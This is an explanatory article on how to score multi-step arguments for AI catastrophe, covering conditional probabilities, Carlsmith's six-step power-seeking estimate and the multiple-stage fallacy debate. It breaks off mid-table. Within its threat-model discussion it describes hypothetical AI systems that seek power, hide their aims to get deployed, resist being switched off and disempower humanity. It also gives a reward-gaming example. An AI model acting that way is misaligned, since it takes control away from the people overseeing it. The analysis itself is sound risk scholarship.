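# How to score multi-step arguments for AI catastrophe when each step is uncertain

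## What a multi-step argument for AI catastrophe is, and what it means to score one

A multi-step argument for AI catastrophe is a chain of claims that leads from the development of artificial intelligence to a disaster for humanity. Each claim is uncertain, and the conclusion needs all of them. Such arguments vary in length and wording, but many resemble this one:

1. People build AI systems that outperform humans at most important kinds of work.
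2. At least one of these systems is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend.
3. Nobody corrects the system or shuts it down in time.
4. The system disempowers humanity, so that people permanently lose control over their own future.

Each numbered claim is a step. Suppose someone thinks each of the four steps is about 70% likely. Multiplying the probabilities, 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, gives about 0.24, so by this method the catastrophe will probably not happen, even though each step is likely. Scoring the argument means turning judgments about the steps into one number or verdict for the whole, and people who agree about every step can still disagree about how to do this.

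### Probabilities of single steps and of chains

The probabilities in these arguments are degrees of belief. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so a figure of 0.7 expresses how confident a particular person is, given what that person knows. In betting terms, someone whose degree of belief is 0.7 regards 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. P(doom) is the nickname for the degree of belief that AI will end in catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define it as a subjective probability and point out that there is no standard method for calculating it.

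The rules for combining probabilities are the same for any subject, so a commute can illustrate them. A woman takes a bus and then a train to work, and she arrives on time only if both are punctual. Over 100 working days, each is punctual on 80. If their delays were independent, we would expect her to arrive on time on about 64 days, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. But bad weather tends to delay both. Suppose the train is punctual on 76 of the 80 days when the bus is punctual. She then arrives on time on 76 days.

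The useful figure for the train is therefore 76 out of 80, or 0.95. This is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. In symbols, the probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

In a multi-step argument, the conditional probability of a step is its probability assuming all earlier steps have come true. Two claims, A and B, are independent when assuming one is true does not change the probability of the other, so that P(B | A) = P(B). The bus and the train are not independent, because assuming the bus is on time raises the probability that the train is on time from 0.80 to 0.95.

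Rearranging the definition gives the product rule. The probability that all steps hold is the first step's probability times the conditional probability of each later one:

P(1, 2, 3 and 4) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × P(4 | 1, 2 and 3).

The rule holds whether or not the steps are independent. Independence matters only when multiplying plain probabilities instead of conditional ones. So 0.24 is the right score for the AI argument if the four 70% figures are conditional probabilities. If they are plain probabilities, which assume nothing about the other steps, the answer could be anywhere from 0 to 0.7. It is 0.7 if the steps always hold or fail together. It can be 0 because the four 30% chances of failure add up to more than 100%, so it is possible that at least one step fails in every case.

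An argument is conjunctive if the outcome needs every listed step to hold. It is disjunctive if any one of several routes is enough. An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, gives the consequence for each: a conjunctive outcome is at most as probable as any single condition, and a disjunctive outcome is at least as probable as any single condition. The commute contains both patterns. Arriving on time takes two punctual vehicles, and it happens on 76 days, fewer than the 80 for either vehicle alone. Arriving late takes only one late vehicle, and it happens on 24 days, more than the 20 for either alone. (The sum is 20 + 20 − 16, since on 16 days both are late and simple addition would count those days twice.)

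The four-step argument for AI catastrophe can be reversed in the same way. It is conjunctive as an argument for catastrophe but disjunctive as an argument for safety, because the failure of any one step blocks this path to disaster. Other paths could still lead there, so the score of 0.24 is only the probability of catastrophe by this one. The Forum entry cites the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model of power-seeking AI, with six conditions that must all hold, as conjunctive, and a model by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as disjunctive. It treats both forms as simplifications, since a real disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is.

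### What the score is for

A person may score an argument to set a degree of belief, to reach a verdict on it, or to decide about precautions. The commuter's degree of belief that she will be on time is 0.76. If a colleague asks for a yes or no on whether she will be on time, she can reasonably say yes, and still take an earlier bus on the morning of a job interview. These responses are consistent, but a scoring method that suits one purpose may serve another badly.

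Degrees of belief must obey the product rule, so nobody can coherently be 70% confident in the conclusion of the four-step argument and only 50% confident in one of its steps. A verdict is coarser because it only sorts claims into accepted and rejected at some threshold. With a threshold of one half, claims at 0.51 and 0.99 get the same treatment. Judges and jurors have to turn uncertain findings into one verdict whenever a plaintiff must prove several elements, the separate facts, such as negligence and causation, that make up a legal claim. Legal scholars dispute whether the standard of proof, which in most civil cases is "more likely than not", should apply to each element or to the whole claim.

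Much of the survey data on AI risk consists of verdicts. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) had 111 AI experts rate their agreement with nine statements. 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. The two answers are consistent for anyone who thinks catastrophe is improbable but still worth guarding against.

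In the simplest case, a precaution that costs C and would reliably prevent a loss of L is worth taking on average when the probability of the loss exceeds C / L. If the loss is a hundred times the cost, the threshold is 1%. Scores of 0.24 and 0.7 then lead to the same decision, even though only 0.7 means that catastrophe is more likely than not. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". Extinction would still be unlikely at 10%, so Nanda's remark makes sense as a judgment about how much danger is tolerable.

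IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey of national security professionals, a rare case of people comparing their probability with a threshold of their own. In it, 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for pushing to maintain US leadership in AI. The formula C / L is cruder than any real decision of this kind. It assumes that the precaution works and that the loss can be quantified, and people dispute both assumptions when the loss is the end of humanity.

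Rough numbers may still be better than none. Katja Grace, who leads a recurring survey of AI researchers, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that policy decisions are bets on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes the guesses down. Governments that rush a technology, or regulate it carefully, have already guessed how large the harms and benefits will be. Grace does not claim that the survey's figures are very reliable, and thinks they are often a better reason to urgently analyze the question further than to act on the exact percentages.

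### Why published estimates are hard to compare

Two people who publish different values of P(doom) may disagree about AI, or they may have answered different questions.

Arguments for AI catastrophe sometimes end in different outcomes. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Extinction and permanent disempowerment are both existential in this sense, although everyone might survive disempowerment. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which relays a BBC report. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of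 a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", as quoted in Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The four-step argument ends at about the point Christiano describes. To reach extinction, it would need a fifth step, in which a disempowered humanity dies out. Unless that step is certain, the score falls below 0.24.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites two more figures that look similar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. The survey question assumed that AI able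 to outperform humans on all tasks had been developed, while Amodei's quoted words contain no such condition. An estimate with this condition treats the first step of the argument as already true. In the four-step example, dropping the first factor raises the score from 0.24 to 0.34, even though no one's estimate for any step has changed.

How much the date and the condition matter is clearest where one group of people answers several versions of a question. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did so between May 19 and June 10, 2026, with results in Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The panel defined a catastrophe by deaths: within five years, AI directly causes the death of over a tenth of the people who were alive when the period began. In the slow scenario AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans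 at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median experts' probabilities were these:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The largest figure is 125 times the smallest, even though the panel and the definition of catastrophe were the same. A looser definition raises the estimate further. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

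The definitions also can't always be ranked from narrow to broad. This panel would count an AI-assisted pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, even if the survivors remained in charge and so were not permanently disempowered. It would not count a permanent loss of control in which nobody was killed, although that would be disempowerment. An estimate for one definition is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound for the other.

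### How widely experts differ

Experts disagree even when they answer an identically worded question, so differences of definition do not explain all of the disagreement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey randomly assigned variants of its extinction question, and 1,321 people received the most general one, which asked how likely it is that further progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarises the replies, which ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. The median was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%.

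Some of this spread may still arise because the question sets no date. But a variant with a limit of one hundred years produced a similar median, and according to AI Impacts the medians for all the variants were 5% or 10%. Only 15% of the researchers Grace's team contacted took part, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. But the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The survey's age is now a greater weakness. AI has advanced so much since October 2023 that the survey is better evidence of how much experts disagree than of the numbers they would give today.

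Estimates also depend a great deal on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question from the audience of an event at Harvard University, surveyed before the event began. The audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one cause. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes another survey, in which a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI and did not find them fixated on existential threats. That finding is compatible with a median of 5%, because a researcher can hold that probability and still worry more about a more immediate problem.

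The most extreme estimates Field cites are 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and effectively zero, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. (Grey and Segerie list Yampolskiy at 99.9%, which makes survival ten times less likely.) Field's respondents fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive for self-preservation. The two groups disagree about particular steps, roughly the second and third in the argument above, and a single overall percentage doesn't show this.

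Two people can agree on the total and still disagree about the steps. If one gives the four steps conditional probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, and the other gives 0.47 to each, both totals are about 5%. The first person expects powerful, misaligned AI, and their total is low almost entirely because they expect somebody to stop it, so any weakening of the ability to shut systems down would alarm them. Raising the third step to 0.5 would increase the first person's total to 24% but leave the second person's at about 5%.

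## Multiplying the steps: Carlsmith's six-premise estimate

A total probability is easier to examine when its author publishes a number for every step. The fullest example is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Carlsmith gave each of the six premises introduced earlier a conditional probability, then multiplied the probabilities to reach about a 5% chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

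### APS systems and the six steps

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. That model is good enough to represent what the system would gain from having more power over people and its surroundings. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, plans its moves, but it models only the game, so it has no strategic awareness. A language model that writes a business plan on request counts as planning only if it writes the plan to advance an objective of its own.

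Together, the three properties give a system a reason to seek power. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any objective, and a system that plans and understands its situation can recognize this.

| Step, by 2070 | Conditional probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
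| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

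Each percentage assumes that all the earlier steps hold, so the product rule applies.

For step 1, Carlsmith used his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on expert opinion and research at Open Philanthropy. He assigns 80% to step 2 because many of the jobs people want AI to do seem to require planning and an understanding of the wider world. The other 20% mainly covers a future in which collections of specialized programs do those jobs instead.

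Carlsmith found step 3 hard to judge and settled on 40%. Developers select AI systems for behavior they can measure, and they don't directly control or understand the objectives that result, so a system that would never seek power is probably very hard to build. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and 50 years is a long time to make progress on that. Developers would also have to consider a dangerous system good enough to deploy, perhaps because it hides its aims or because they are rushing to keep up with competitors, and testing would expose many such systems first.

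Carlsmith gives step 4 a higher probability, 65%, because if steps 2 and 3 hold, dangerous systems are tempting to use, and some of the many companies and governments involved will probably be careless. The estimate is no higher because smaller accidents would probably come first and give people a chance to react. Step 5 drops to 40% because the trillion dollars of damage required by step 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is still very far from the end of human control. Step 6, which Carlsmith had thought about least, gets 95%. The remaining 5% covers the possibility that AI systems take over and then create a good future.

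Steps 3 and 5 lower the final probability the most. Someone who accepted the other four numbers but assigned 80% to each of these would get 21%, four times Carlsmith's result.

A critic can also argue for lower probabilities. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a 2025 version of the argument with the same six steps and finds the usual support for steps 3 and 4 too weak. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. So the argument must show both that power would be useful to an AI system and that the system would care so little about the consequences that it would accept the disempowerment of humanity to gain power.

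Thorstad grants that training can instill the wrong goal. In one experiment, a program rewarded for minimizing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. But he points out that many such examples involve very simple programs, and that language models understand what people mean much better. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence about how an AI agent would behave over a long task with real resources. Still, Thorstad's argument is a reason to lower the probabilities for steps 3 and 4, and anyone it persuades can put smaller numbers in the table and multiply again.

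### Carlsmith's doubts about his own number

Carlsmith lists three ways that multiplying many steps might mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, and so treat the later ones as less connected to them than they are. They may also be reluctant to give anything a very high probability, so that every extra step lowers the final probability. Someone who never goes above 95% will give an argument with six practically certain steps at most 74%, and one with twenty at most 36%. Finally, the conclusion may be true even if some of the steps are false. These worries overlap with what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

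He accepts that the last one applies to his own argument, which makes 5% a lower bound. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy a dangerous one by accident. A system that falls short of the APS definition might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The figure would still cover only AI systems that seize power against their makers' intentions, not people who use obedient AI to seize power.

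Using fewer steps can also mislead, because someone who forecasts the catastrophe directly, or in two broad steps, may not notice how many separate things have to happen. Some outcomes do depend on many conditions, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

As a partial check, Carlsmith added an appendix that restates the argument in three other forms. One has only three steps:

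1. APS systems become feasible: 65%.
2. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones: 35%.
3. The dangerous ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale: 20%.

The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. Another form makes the same three points positively, as reasons why all will be well. APS systems don't become feasible (35%). If they do, making them safe isn't much harder (65%). If it is, they still don't cause a catastrophe (80%). Any one of these is enough for safety, so multiplying them would be a mistake. The right calculation adds up the separate ways of staying safe:

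0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) = 0.95.

The last form turns all six original steps into positive ones, with probabilities of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. It also gives about a 95% probability of safety.

This agreement is weak evidence that the wording made no difference. Each positive figure is 100% minus the matching negative one, so the totals were bound to agree. Carlsmith had deliberately kept his numbers consistent, and he admits that he was too used to the six steps for the exercise to remove much bias. The three-step version scores slightly lower than the six-step one, although it drops the requirement of strong incentives and so can't be less likely. Rounding explains this, since raising the last figure from 20% to 25% would bring the total to 5.7%. A better test would give different versions to different people. He also suggests splitting the argument into many more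 steps to expose assumptions hidden inside the six, but doesn't try it.

Carlsmith's numbers for the steps already include some general skepticism. The whole picture struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also notes that the people he discusses AI risk with most are heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to allow for both points, but only roughly.

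The total is also very sensitive to the estimates for each step, ranging from about 0.1% to about 40% when Carlsmith entered low and high values. Six steps at 32% each give 0.1%, and six at 86% each give 40%, so the estimates don't have to be extreme to produce this range. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has put the risk at 10% to 20% and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Carlsmith gives numbers anyway because a phrase like "significant risk" is even vaguer and makes it harder for people to find out where they disagree.

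### Whether 5% is overconfident

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to a draft of the report that a 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that none will happen by 2070, which seemed to him far too high. He thought the world already looked like one where this catastrophe happens unless something surprising prevents it, and he asked what evidence could raise Carlsmith's estimate above 5% or 6% if present evidence couldn't. Bensinger argued that someone who studies a question carefully shouldn't end up about 95% confident of the wrong answer, and he suspected that the method was flawed. He did see one possible defense, which is that if an urn holds balls of seventeen colors, you may still be justifiably confident after years of study that the next ball won't be magenta.

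Carlsmith replied that 5% might be too low or too high. But he saw nothing strange in being confident that a particular danger won't kill or disempower everyone, since whether that confidence is justified depends on the evidence about the danger. He would give a higher number if the reasons for doubt in his report turned out to be weak, if a body of experts as well established as climate scientists, with models as good as theirs, agreed on a much higher figure, or if people with a record of predicting such catastrophes decades ahead were predicting this one.

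He also gave the example of Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. Even if Bob's next prediction will be right, the world looks the same beforehand as it would if he were wrong, so it is still reasonable to doubt him. This partly answers the objection. A low probability isn't a mistake just because the event then happens, and someone who gives 5% to each of many events should expect about one in twenty to occur. But the example doesn't show that predictions of AI catastrophe deserve as little trust as Bob's.

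Bensinger added that 5% is as extreme as 95%, because both are very confident predictions. Another participant disagreed, arguing that most events as specific as humans building an AI that permanently disempowers them never happen, so a low number is the natural starting point without a good argument for such an event.

Bensinger's and Carlsmith's numbers suggest that they disagree mainly about how likely the steps are. Bensinger put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 95% if the first AI systems to match top scientists in two unrelated fields are about as opaque as the models of 2020 and nothing has upended the world order by then. Carlsmith's numbers imply about 8% once APS systems are feasible. The conditions differ, but to get 95% by multiplying Carlsmith's steps, steps 2 to 6 would have to average 99%. A general reluctance to use high numbers can hardly explain why he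 put two of those steps at 40%. Carlsmith expected that few critics would accept his six numbers and reject only the multiplication.

### The rise to more than 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate for 2070 was now above 10%, but he gave no new numbers for the steps. Carlsmith (2023), which introduces a shorter version of the report, also gives more than 10%, but for the chance that he lives to see AI systems permanently disempower humanity. That estimate has no fixed date and covers only the first five steps. In November 2025 he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. He still put the chance that advanced AI destroys or disempowers humanity in double digits.

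He came to think 5% was too low soon after the report appeared, and a simple calculation shows why. To find the probability of catastrophe once step 1 has come true, divide the total by the probability of step 1:

P(all six steps | step 1) = 0.051 / 0.65 = 0.079.

Carlsmith's original numbers therefore implied about 92% confidence in safety even in a world that already had APS systems. When he imagined facing machines that surpass people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to put the risk much higher than 8%. Anyone can run the same test on their own estimate. Someone who expects to put the risk at 30% once APS systems exist, and who thinks there is a 65% chance they will, should already put it at about 20%.

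The test only works if the later judgment is better informed. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will feel more afraid on the plane, but this is no reason to think now that the plane will crash. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen much more evidence by then.

Some increases in worry are predictable and still reasonable. In an example Carlsmith takes from Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your probability of dying is now 8%. You will probably see no sign, and your probability of dying will then rise to 10%. It can't be 10% already, because there is a 20% chance that you will see the sign and the probability will fall to zero.

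A coherent person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. So they never think it more than 50% likely that their probability will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. By this standard, Carlsmith should have thought in 2021 that his 5% estimate would probably not double, but it did within about a year. He may have received surprisingly bad news, but he thinks his original estimate may simply have been wrong. If so, it is better to correct it than to keep it for the sake of consistency.

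### When a step comes true

If steps 1 and 2 both come true, their probabilities become 100% and the remaining four give

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099, or 9.9%.

This is close to Carlsmith's revised figure only by coincidence. If he still assigned probabilities of 65% and 80% to the first two steps in 2022, a total above 10% would imply a probability of catastrophe above 19% once both steps had come true.

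The 9.9% is correct only for someone who learns that the two steps are true and nothing else. People will also learn when and how the steps came true, which can change the later probabilities. Suppose the 65% for step 1 consists of a 26% chance that APS systems arrive before 2040 and a 39% chance that they arrive later, and that the risk of catastrophe is 14% after an early arrival and 4% after a later one. The average risk after step 1 is then 8%, about the same as in Carlsmith's estimate, but someone who sees the systems arrive before 2040 should put the risk at 14%.

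By late 2026 AI had met much of the definition in step 1, most clearly in planning. Early in the year METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, meaning that it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. Stronger models have followed. For strategic awareness, Carlsmith suggests asking whether a system could say what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Current models can answer both questions sensibly, though it is harder to tell how much they use this knowledge in their own plans. AI also surpasses the best humans at some scientific and technical work, but it is unclear whether it can take over whole tasks of this kind almost completely, as Carlsmith requires.

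The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded, according to Axios, that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. Step 1 requires less than that, because Carlsmith deliberately included systems too weak to be much of a threat by themselves. The finding is therefore mainly evidence that step 5 can't happen yet.

Step 2 also looks close to true, since companies are already spending heavily to build and sell AI agents. It could still fail if, by the time full APS systems are feasible, some other design does the same work better. But the remaining doubt about these two steps makes little difference, since putting 95% on each instead of 100% only lowers the total to 8.9%.

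The later steps matter much more, above all step 3. Carlsmith's 40% partly reflected the hope that researchers would have 50 years to learn how to make such systems safe. If the systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had far less time, and steps 4 and 5 will have longer to happen before 2070. But today's AI grew out of language models, which understand ordinary instructions, and Thorstad counts this as a reason to expect less extreme misalignment. If steps 1 and 2 are certain and the last three are unchanged, raising step 3 to 60% gives a total of 15%, and lowering it to 20% brings the total back to 5%.

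## The charge of a multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give a low result, which Carlsmith saw as a danger to watch for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks it is a reason not to multiply steps at all. His case became well known through the example of a forecast about an American election.

### Silver's forecast for Trump

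In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each stage, and multiplying six halves gives 1/64, or about 1.6%.

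By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four steps. Yudkowsky pointed out in a Facebook post that prediction markets, where the prices of bets serve as probabilities, now put Trump's chance of the nomination at 74%. Silver's estimates for the two remaining steps multiplied to 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Yudkowsky accepted a low starting figure, since Trump's success surprised many people. He objected that Silver had in effect predicted that Trump would still have a 50% chance at each of the last two steps even after passing the first four.

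Yudkowsky blamed three errors for results like this. The first is to multiply unconditional probabilities instead of conditional ones. Silver knew the rule, but when he thought about the spring of 2016, he was probably picturing Trump as the weak candidate he then seemed to be, rather than one who had just beaten most of the field. Yudkowsky suspects that even people who try to condition properly adjust too little, because an imagined surprise changes their minds much less than a real one.

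The second error is to overlook other routes to the outcome and so treat an unnecessary step as necessary. Yudkowsky didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case. Arbital's later version gives an example from that case, because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth step to avoid a convention fight in the sixth. But this could equally be an example of the first error. If the sixth step only means that the convention doesn't deny Trump the nomination, it was necessary, and its conditional probability was close to 100% once he had a majority of the delegates.

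The third error is a preference for middling probabilities, which Carlsmith also worried about. If the list of steps is long enough, this preference lowers the final probability even when the audience supplies the numbers, so a skeptic who wants a low answer has a motive to keep adding steps. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable. To match the market, Silver would have needed about 90% for the fifth step and 80% for the sixth, and 90% seems reckless to anyone who has learned that predictions made with that much confidence often fail more than one time in ten.

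Yudkowsky had earlier called the mistake the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events alone, and a person anxious to avoid it may too readily trust an estimate made by multiplying many probabilities. He advised giving up this style of reasoning altogether, and Arbital quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology".

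### What one nomination can show

Trump went on to win, which favors forecasts that gave him a higher chance but doesn't by itself prove the 2% wrong. A forecast of 12%, for example, would have given his win six times the probability that Silver did. But one result can't show whether people who multiply steps usually end up too low. Testing that would take a large collection of such forecasts, including the many that were forgotten because the candidate lost as expected.

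The comparison with the market is a better test than the final result, since it concerns only the last two steps, but it is still not very strong. Silver's 25% was an average over all the ways Trump might pass the first four steps, from narrow escapes to landslides, and by March traders knew which of these had happened. If 25% was the right average, the probability could still reach 74% or more in up to about a third of cases (0.25 / 0.74 = 0.34). The last two steps also don't explain most of the low total. Replacing Silver's 25% with the market's 74% raises the original forecast from 1.6% to only 4.6%. The rest of the pessimism comes from the 50% chance given to each of the four earlier steps, which the comparison doesn't test.

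Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, found a problem that anyone could have noticed before the voting began. All 17 Republican candidates had to gain attention, withstand scrutiny, win early states and collect delegates. If each had a 1/64 chance, their chances would add up to only 27%, not the 100% required for somebody to win. Equal shares would be about 6% each, and Trump was leading the polls. Silver could reply that Trump was weaker than his rivals at several steps, and the Bar-Yams grant that some of the steps look peculiar to him. But then at least one rival must have had a much better than 50% chance at most of the steps. The Bar-Yams attribute the mistake to ignoring dependence between the steps, since strengths that help a candidate at one step also help at the next.

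Small changes to the steps' probabilities would have fixed the forecast. Six steps at 62% each give 6%, and six at 69% give 11%. In May 2016 Silver suggested that 10% to 12% would have been a more sensible starting estimate. Sam Wang, who ran a rival election site at Princeton, criticized this range in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016) as high enough to spare Silver some embarrassment and low enough to keep him credible. He doubted that Silver would have revised anything if Trump had lost.

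Silver called his early forecasts overconfident and didn't blame bad luck, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. He said that most of the problem may have been that they were "educated guesses" with no statistical model behind them. Before the 2012 election, he had criticized experts for being too sure that another outsider, Herman Cain, would fail. Cain dropped out a month later, and Silver said he "over-learned" the lesson and was too sure that Trump would fail. He warned that commentators could now make the opposite mistake and overrate the next candidate who resembled Trump.

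### Kaufman's defense

Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work for him. That would require a company to freeze him after death and people in the future to be able to revive him. Kaufman listed some thirty things that could go wrong, gave each a probability, and arrived at a low chance of success.

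Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote had explained. For example, a collapse of society would also ruin his cryonics company, so his estimate of the company's chance of failing assumed that society survives. He had also considered other routes to revival. Doctors might revive the frozen body itself instead of scanning the brain and simulating it on a computer, but he put the chance of that below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are so toxic.

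He accepted part of the charge about middling numbers. His first version had so many entries for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. In a later version he removed most of that, along with the steps he thought very likely to succeed. He denied being a motivated skeptic. He wanted cryonics to work, and before doing the calculation he had chosen a probability above which he would sign up.

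Kaufman conceded most on the difficulty of imagining a surprise. He had tried to allow for it. For example, he gave a low probability to a simulated person being too expensive to run, because a world able to scan brains would probably have very cheap computing. He still called the difficulty a real drawback and a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A reader of the Forum copy of Yudkowsky's post showed how large the problem could be. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that he would be properly frozen and stay frozen. If he was, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become popular and successful, which would make it more likely that somebody would develop the technology for revival. Most of the later figures would need to change, and it is hard to revise so many at once for a world one doesn't expect to see.

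Kaufman defended the method by pointing to businesses that estimate how many people will buy something. Suppose that 10% of a website's visitors click on a product, 30% of those start an order, and half of those pay. Out of 1,000 visitors, 15 will buy. Kaufman says that such estimates do much better than guessing the final rate directly. But a business can count the people who reach each step, so its rates are already conditional on the earlier steps, whereas people forecasting AI catastrophe have to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. The example supports multiplying the probabilities but gives little reason to trust guesses about events that have never happened.

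Another commenter recalled forecasting for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, where the top forecasters used this method "all the time" and nobody seemed to think it inaccurate. This is one person's memory, and we don't know how well the same forecasters would have done without the method, but it counts against the view that multiplying steps is a mistake only careless people make. Kaufman asked for more examples of both success and failure, because two cases Yudkowsky had picked as bad examples couldn't show how the method usually performs.

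Several readers objected to the word "fallacy" because it could refer either to the particular mistakes on Yudkowsky's list or simply to dividing an event into steps. A critic who confuses the two can dismiss an estimate for having many steps, without finding anything wrong with it. Kaufman had not made some of the mistakes that Yudkowsky alleged.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

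The charge came up again in a debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if people built it with anything like present methods. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment. He listed five ways humanity might avoid the catastrophe and multiplied the chances that each would fail.

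| Survival story | Chance it succeeds | Chance it fails | Running product of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
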